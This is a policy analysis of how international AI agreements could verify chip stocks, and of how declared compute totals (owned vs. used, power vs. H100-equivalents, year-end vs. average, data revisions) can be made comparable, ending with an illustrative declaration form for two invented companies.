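|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site and installing cameras | now, if inspectors have access | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | soon, with little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
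| Cloud companies' billing records | now, but separately for each company | Ansari |
| Power meters | now, for rough checks | Ansari |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | under two years to design and test one version | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Counters inside chips that record operations securely | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more years to spread | Ansari |

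Nvidia's H100 contains counters for operations and memory use, but Ansari considers them weak evidence against a determined cheat because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. He finds that the methods most useful for a treaty are also the least mature. Baker and colleagues similarly concluded in 2025 that states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They also found that the effectiveness of whistleblowers and interviews depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

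A check of the stock alone could therefore begin as soon as holders agreed to admit inspectors. The workload seems manageable. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) reports that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Baker's 2023 study cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres. Visiting 1,000 sites three times a year would be about as much work as the IAEA already does.

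### Inspectors and secrets

Developers may fear that an inspector will steal a model, learn how their software works or plant a device in a server. For a simple count, inspectors can read each chip's identifier while the operator's staff handle the machine, and they don't need access to its memory or network. Under START I, a nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, the host country escorted inspectors, controlled their travel and supplied some of their equipment. The inspectors could check that equipment for tampering by testing it against known standards.

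Electronic monitoring is harder to agree on, because each side may suspect the other's devices. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, despite decades of talks. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides examine devices before installation and that both guard small computing clusters, where inspectors could analyse sensitive records without taking them away. This distrust is another reason to begin with a physical count, which needs little more than a list, a camera and a screwdriver.

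Inspectors can also limit what they ask for. An article in War on the Rocks, a security-policy magazine, describes a joint secretariat that would receive only narrowly defined records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and request access to a site when the evidence suggested a violation. For the inventory, a chip holder could give inspectors a coded fingerprint of each entry, made from the serial number, the location and a long random number. When inspectors chose an entry, the holder would reveal those details so that they could check them against the fingerprint. The holder couldn't change the list afterwards, and inspectors would learn the details only of the chips they sampled.

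Inspectors would still learn where the data centres are. Baker notes that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But they did so after the Cuban Missile Crisis had made the danger obvious, and he expects states to accept less intrusion for AI while they consider its risks less urgent.

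## What makes totals comparable across developers and years?

Two declared totals can both pass inspection and still be impossible to compare if one covers chips owned and the other chips used, or if one dates from June and the other from December. Public estimates for five American developers show how much a ranking or growth rate depends on these details.

### Who had the most compute at the end of 2025?

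Epoch AI estimates that the five developers could use this much computing capacity in December 2025, in H100-equivalents (dense 8-bit speed relative to an H100):

| Developer | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
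| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals overlap too much to rank all five, but some pairs are much easier to rank than others. Below is a rough calculation of the chance that each comparison is right, assuming that the errors are independent and that each estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low.

| Comparison | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had more than Google DeepMind | about 60% |
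| Anthropic had more than Meta's laboratory | about 70% |
| Google DeepMind had more than Anthropic | about 80% |
| OpenAI had more than Anthropic | about 90% |
| Meta's laboratory had more than SpaceXAI | about 95% |
| OpenAI had more than Meta's laboratory | about 95% |

Epoch AI interprets its table similarly, except that it considers Anthropic "almost certainly" well behind OpenAI. Its other evidence includes OpenAI's fundraising, which was about 50% greater than Anthropic's in 2025. The ranking is also more certain than the intervals suggest, because the two estimates share some errors. Both rely on power figures from OpenAI and partly on the same mix of Nvidia chips.

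OpenAI's 10% lead over Google DeepMind is also small compared with OpenAI's growth. Its capacity grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. At a steady rate, that is 13% a month, or 10% in a little over three weeks. A ranking this close is therefore meaningful only if both counts have the same date.

It is unclear whether OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in 2025 or was already ahead. The central estimates for the end of 2024 put Google DeepMind ahead, with 420,000 H100e to OpenAI's 384,000, but Epoch AI's alternative estimate from OpenAI's spending is 506,000, which would put OpenAI ahead in both years. The Google DeepMind figure is weaker still because it depends on an estimate of the laboratory's share of Google's compute in 2024, which Epoch AI calls "a fairly unprincipled guess".

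### The same companies ranked as owners

Ranking the companies by the chips they own gives a very different order. These are Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025:

| Company | Owned (H100e) | Used by its AI developer (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4.98 million | 1.58 million |
| Meta | 2.31 million | 1.00 million |
| SpaceX | about 0.55 million | 0.62 million |
| OpenAI | almost none | 1.74 million |
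| Anthropic | almost none | 1.19 million |

OpenAI moves from first place to the bottom. Meta owned more computing capacity than OpenAI used, but Meta's laboratory very probably had less than OpenAI. So "Meta has more compute than OpenAI" is true of Meta's purchases and OpenAI's rentals, but probably false of the two companies' AI developers.

Ranking companies by the compute they use shows who could train the largest model next month, while ranking them by the compute they own shows who could refuse to renew a rental. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on that list, although Epoch AI thinks they used 15–20% of the compute in operation.

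Labels for owners and users need dates too. In a history of the largest data centres, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, although Anthropic didn't rent the site until May 2026. The label is right today, but a total of Anthropic's 2024 compute based on it would wrongly include 100,000 H100s that xAI was using.

### Did OpenAI grow ninefold or seventeenfold?

Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's capacity grew by a factor of 9.5 in electric power and by a factor of about 17 in H100-equivalents. Both figures are correct, because each watt did more computing at the end than at the start:

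| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW | × 9.5 |
| H100e per megawatt | 515 | 643 | 917 | × 1.8 |
| H100e | 103,000 | 386,000 | 1.74 million | × 17 |

OpenAI's capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e) grew about 17-fold, because its power grew 9.5-fold and its computing per watt grew 1.8-fold (9.5 × 1.8 ≈ 17). Power contributed much more than computing per watt. If OpenAI had expanded to 1.9 GW with the same mix of chips as in 2023, it would have had about 980,000 H100e. With the 2025 mix but only 0.2 GW, it would have had about 183,000.

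The 2023 figure of 515 H100e per megawatt matches a fleet with half its power going to A100s and half to H100s. Computing per watt rose by 25% in 2024 and 43% in 2025, when Blackwell chips arrived in large numbers.

The number of chips grew more slowly than either measure. At the wattages Epoch AI uses, the fleet grew about sevenfold, from roughly 180,000 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.2 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI could therefore report sevenfold, ninefold or seventeenfold growth for the same fleet. Comparing its growth in H100-equivalents with a rival's growth in chips would make OpenAI appear to have grown more than twice as fast, even if the two had bought identical hardware.

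The factor of 9.5 is imprecise because the power figures are rounded. The true factor could be anywhere from 7.4 (0.25 to 1.85 GW) to 13 (0.15 to 1.95 GW). Epoch AI measured the bars in OpenAI's chart, but their heights matched the rounded labels and so added no precision. Rounding hardly affects the factor of 1.8, because Epoch's model calculates the H100-equivalents from the same power figures and the errors cancel.

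Google's TPUs are a more recent example. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled because the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful.

Measured growth also depends on which performance the index measures. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a new index for inference, published in November 2026, that accounts for memory and the connections between chips. By that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Switching from one index to the other between two annual reports would badly distort the growth rate.

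A change of method between years can also distort growth estimates. By the central estimates, Anthropic's capacity grew 5.7-fold in 2025, from 209,000 to 1.19 million H100e, but the 2024 figure is based on its spending and the 2025 figure on its power. For OpenAI, the spending method gave a 2024 total 32% higher than the power method did. If the spending method overstated Anthropic's total by the same proportion, Anthropic had only about 159,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and grew 7.5-fold. Either way, Anthropic probably grew faster than OpenAI, but it isn't clear by how much.

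### Year-end and average capacity

The year-end stock is what a developer has for the start of the next year. The average over the year determines how much computation the developer could have done in that year. If a fleet grows by a factor of *g* over the year at a steady rate, the two are related as follows:

average = year-end stock × (1 − 1/*g*) ÷ ln *g*

Here is the average for a fleet that ends the year with 1 million H100e:

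| Growth during the year | Average over the year (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 30% | 880,000 |
| Twofold | 721,000 |
| Threefold | 607,000 |
| 4.5-fold | 517,000 |

At 4.5-fold growth, OpenAI's year-end stock of 1.74 million corresponds to an average of about 900,000 over the year. A developer that grew by 30% and ended 2025 with 1.2 million would have averaged nearly 1.06 million, so it could have done more computation than OpenAI that year despite finishing with a smaller fleet.

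Real fleets grow in jumps, so a company should publish the average it recorded instead of leaving readers to estimate it with the formula. Epoch AI estimates that the first part of SpaceX's Colossus 2, with 110,000 GB200s, was running by October 2025. Those chips accounted for half of the 554,000 H100e at the two Colossus sites by the end of the year, but they had been running for only about a quarter of the year.

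Different financial years also make totals hard to compare. If SpaceX's reporting year had ended on 30 September, its total could have been half the December figure. Companies can keep their own financial years for reporting money, but they should all count chips on the same date. Most existing estimates use 31 December.

Researchers who work from sales records have to convert companies' financial quarters to calendar quarters. In 2025, Nvidia's third financial quarter ended on 26 October and Broadcom's fourth on 2 November. Epoch AI spreads each company's sales evenly over the days of its financial quarter, then adds them up by calendar quarter. When sales are rising, this method dates some chips slightly too early.

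The most recent quarter is also often incomplete. In its data of 28 January 2026, Epoch AI listed about 23,000 H100s and H200s for the last quarter of 2025, but the entry covered only the 26 days up to the end of Nvidia's quarter. At that rate, the full quarter would have totalled about 82,000. For a separate estimate of the power drawn by the world's AI chips, Epoch AI filled this gap by assuming that sales kept growing at their average rate since early 2024. This is a sensible way to get an early year-end figure, as long as the figure is labelled "provisional".

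### When an old figure changes

Epoch's estimate of the world total rose from "more than 15 million" H100e in January 2026 to about 20 million a few months later. The world had more chips only to the extent that this increase came from new sales, rather than from wider coverage or revisions to old estimates.

The first edition of Epoch AI's estimates dates from 8 January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI then raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36% in late January, and cut its count of Trainium2s from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March.

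The data of 28 January, which Epoch AI broke down by chip and quarter, make it possible to work out roughly what each change did:

| Step | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Sold by September 2025, before the revisions | about 15.8 |
| Newer mix of TPUs | +0.7 |
| Fewer Trainium2s | −0.6 |
| Wider coverage | about 0 |
| Sales in the last quarter of 2025 | about +4 |
| Sold by December 2025, after the revisions | about 20 |

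The first line is the January data's total through September, 16.5 million, with the TPU revision undone. The result fits "more than 15 million". The two revisions nearly cancel, leaving about 16 million, the same figure Epoch AI gave in May for sales up to that point. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from new sales.

The 4 million is the remainder after the other steps, so it includes any rounding error. It is plausible because sales in the previous quarter were 3.9 million in the same data. If the first edition already included some chips from October or later, its starting total was higher and later sales added less, but the revisions would still nearly cancel each other out.

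These revisions don't cancel out for individual companies. Between the editions before and after 29 January, Google's reported TPU capacity through September 2025 rose in three weeks from about 2.1 to 2.8 million H100e, but the increase didn't come from new chips. In March, Amazon appeared to lose more than a million Trainium2s.

Errors in the ownership data caused another false change. Double-counting of Oracle's chips kept that dataset's total near 21 million until 15 April. On 30 April, Epoch AI added an estimate of the Nvidia chips smuggled into China. Nvidia's sales already included these chips, so the addition should have raised China's share without raising the world total. A reader who saw China's total jump that spring could easily have mistaken better coverage for a surge in purchases.

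Published growth rates have changed for similar reasons:

| What Epoch AI measured | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of Nvidia chips since 2019 | 2.3-fold |
| AI chips from all the makers it tracks, since 2022 | 3.3-fold |
| AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | about 2.5-fold |

The table's growth rates cover different makers and different years, so their rise and then fall from top to bottom doesn't show how growth changed over time. The 3.3-fold rate includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold according to Epoch AI, and the 2.5-fold rate starts after that year. Growth did slow after 2023, but the difference between these two rates doesn't measure by how much. Someone who wants to know whether growth is slowing should calculate both rates from the latest edition, for the same makers and for periods of the same length.

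Figures also need to be restated when companies reorganise. SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes AI coding software, in 2026, and Epoch AI expects to count Cursor's compute with SpaceXAI's from now on. Unless it also adds Cursor's compute to the 2025 figure, part of SpaceXAI's growth in 2026 will come from the merger. Meta's laboratory took its present name in 2025, so the 2024 estimate covers an earlier organisation with a somewhat different purpose.

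When counting rules change, publishers should recalculate the old figure by the new rules and show it beside the new one. They should also keep the original figure available and say in a sentence whether the change came from an error, better information or a new definition. Researchers should give the date of the edition they used. Epoch AI updated its chip sales data again on 24 November 2026, so "Epoch's total for 2025" may be a different number next year.

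### An illustrative declaration

The following one-page form contains what a reader needs to compare two developers or two years. It is an illustration, not an existing standard, and the two companies in it, Calder and Northlake, are invented. Calder owns its chips and rents some of them out. Northlake rents most of the chips it uses and leases the rest from a finance company. Both count their chips on 31 December.

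**Chips by model**

| Model and role | H100e per chip | Calder, year 1 | Calder, year 2 | Northlake, year 1 | Northlake, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, operated | 1 | 200,000 | 180,000 | 0 | 0 |
| GB200 package, operated | 2.53 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| H100, rented from others | 1 | 0 | 0 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| GB200 package, rented from others | 2.53 | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
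| Trainium2, rented from others | 0.656 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| GB200 package, rented to others | 2.53 | 0 | 150,000 | 0 | 0 |

**Totals, in thousands of H100e unless stated**

| Line | Calder, year 1 | Calder, year 2 | Northlake, year 1 | Northlake, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operated | 453 | 1,192 | 0 | 101 |
| – of which owned | 453 | 1,192 | 0 | 0 |
| – running | 400 | 950 | 0 | 101 |
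| – idle | 24 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| – awaiting installation | 25 | 192 | 0 | 0 |
| – spare, in repair or retired | 4 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Rented from others | 0 | 0 | 266 | 787 |
| Rented to others | 0 | 380 | 0 | 0 |
| Available for its own use | 424 | 606 | 266 | 888 |
| 90% interval | counted | counted | 260–273 | 875–902 |
| Average available over the year | 330 | 510 | 190 | 516 |
| IT power for the available capacity | 473 MW | 611 MW | 347 MW | 894 MW |

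**Changes since the last report (year 2)**

- Calder received 300,000 GB200s and sold 20,000 H100s.
- Northlake leased 40,000 GB200s, and rented 180,000 more GB200s and 100,000 more Trainium2s than a year earlier.
- Northlake restated its available capacity for year 1 from 216,000 to 266,000 H100e, because it now includes rentals of less than a year.

A company's available capacity includes only the chips it operates that are running or idle, so it excludes Calder's 192,000 H100e awaiting installation. Northlake's interval comes entirely from its Trainium2s, which it buys as computing time and whose number it can estimate only to within 10%. It knows exactly how many GB200s and H100s it has.

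In year 2, Northlake could use 47% more computing capacity than Calder. If Calder had left out the line for chips rented to others, readers would have added its running and idle chips and got 986,000 H100e, 11% more than Northlake's 888,000, and the ranking would have reversed. If Northlake was the customer, both companies' totals would also have included the 380,000 H100e it rented from Calder.

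Readers can also use the form to explain each company's growth. Northlake's available capacity grew 3.3-fold because its power grew 2.6-fold and its computing per watt grew 1.3-fold. Without the restatement, its capacity would have appeared to grow 4.1-fold, because the old total left out 20,000 GB200s on short rentals. Calder's operated chips grew 2.6-fold in H100-equivalents, but the capacity it kept for itself grew by only 43%.

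The two companies had almost the same average capacity over year 2, so they could have done about the same amount of computation. Northlake's large lead in December mostly shows what it can do in year 3, if its suppliers renew the rentals.
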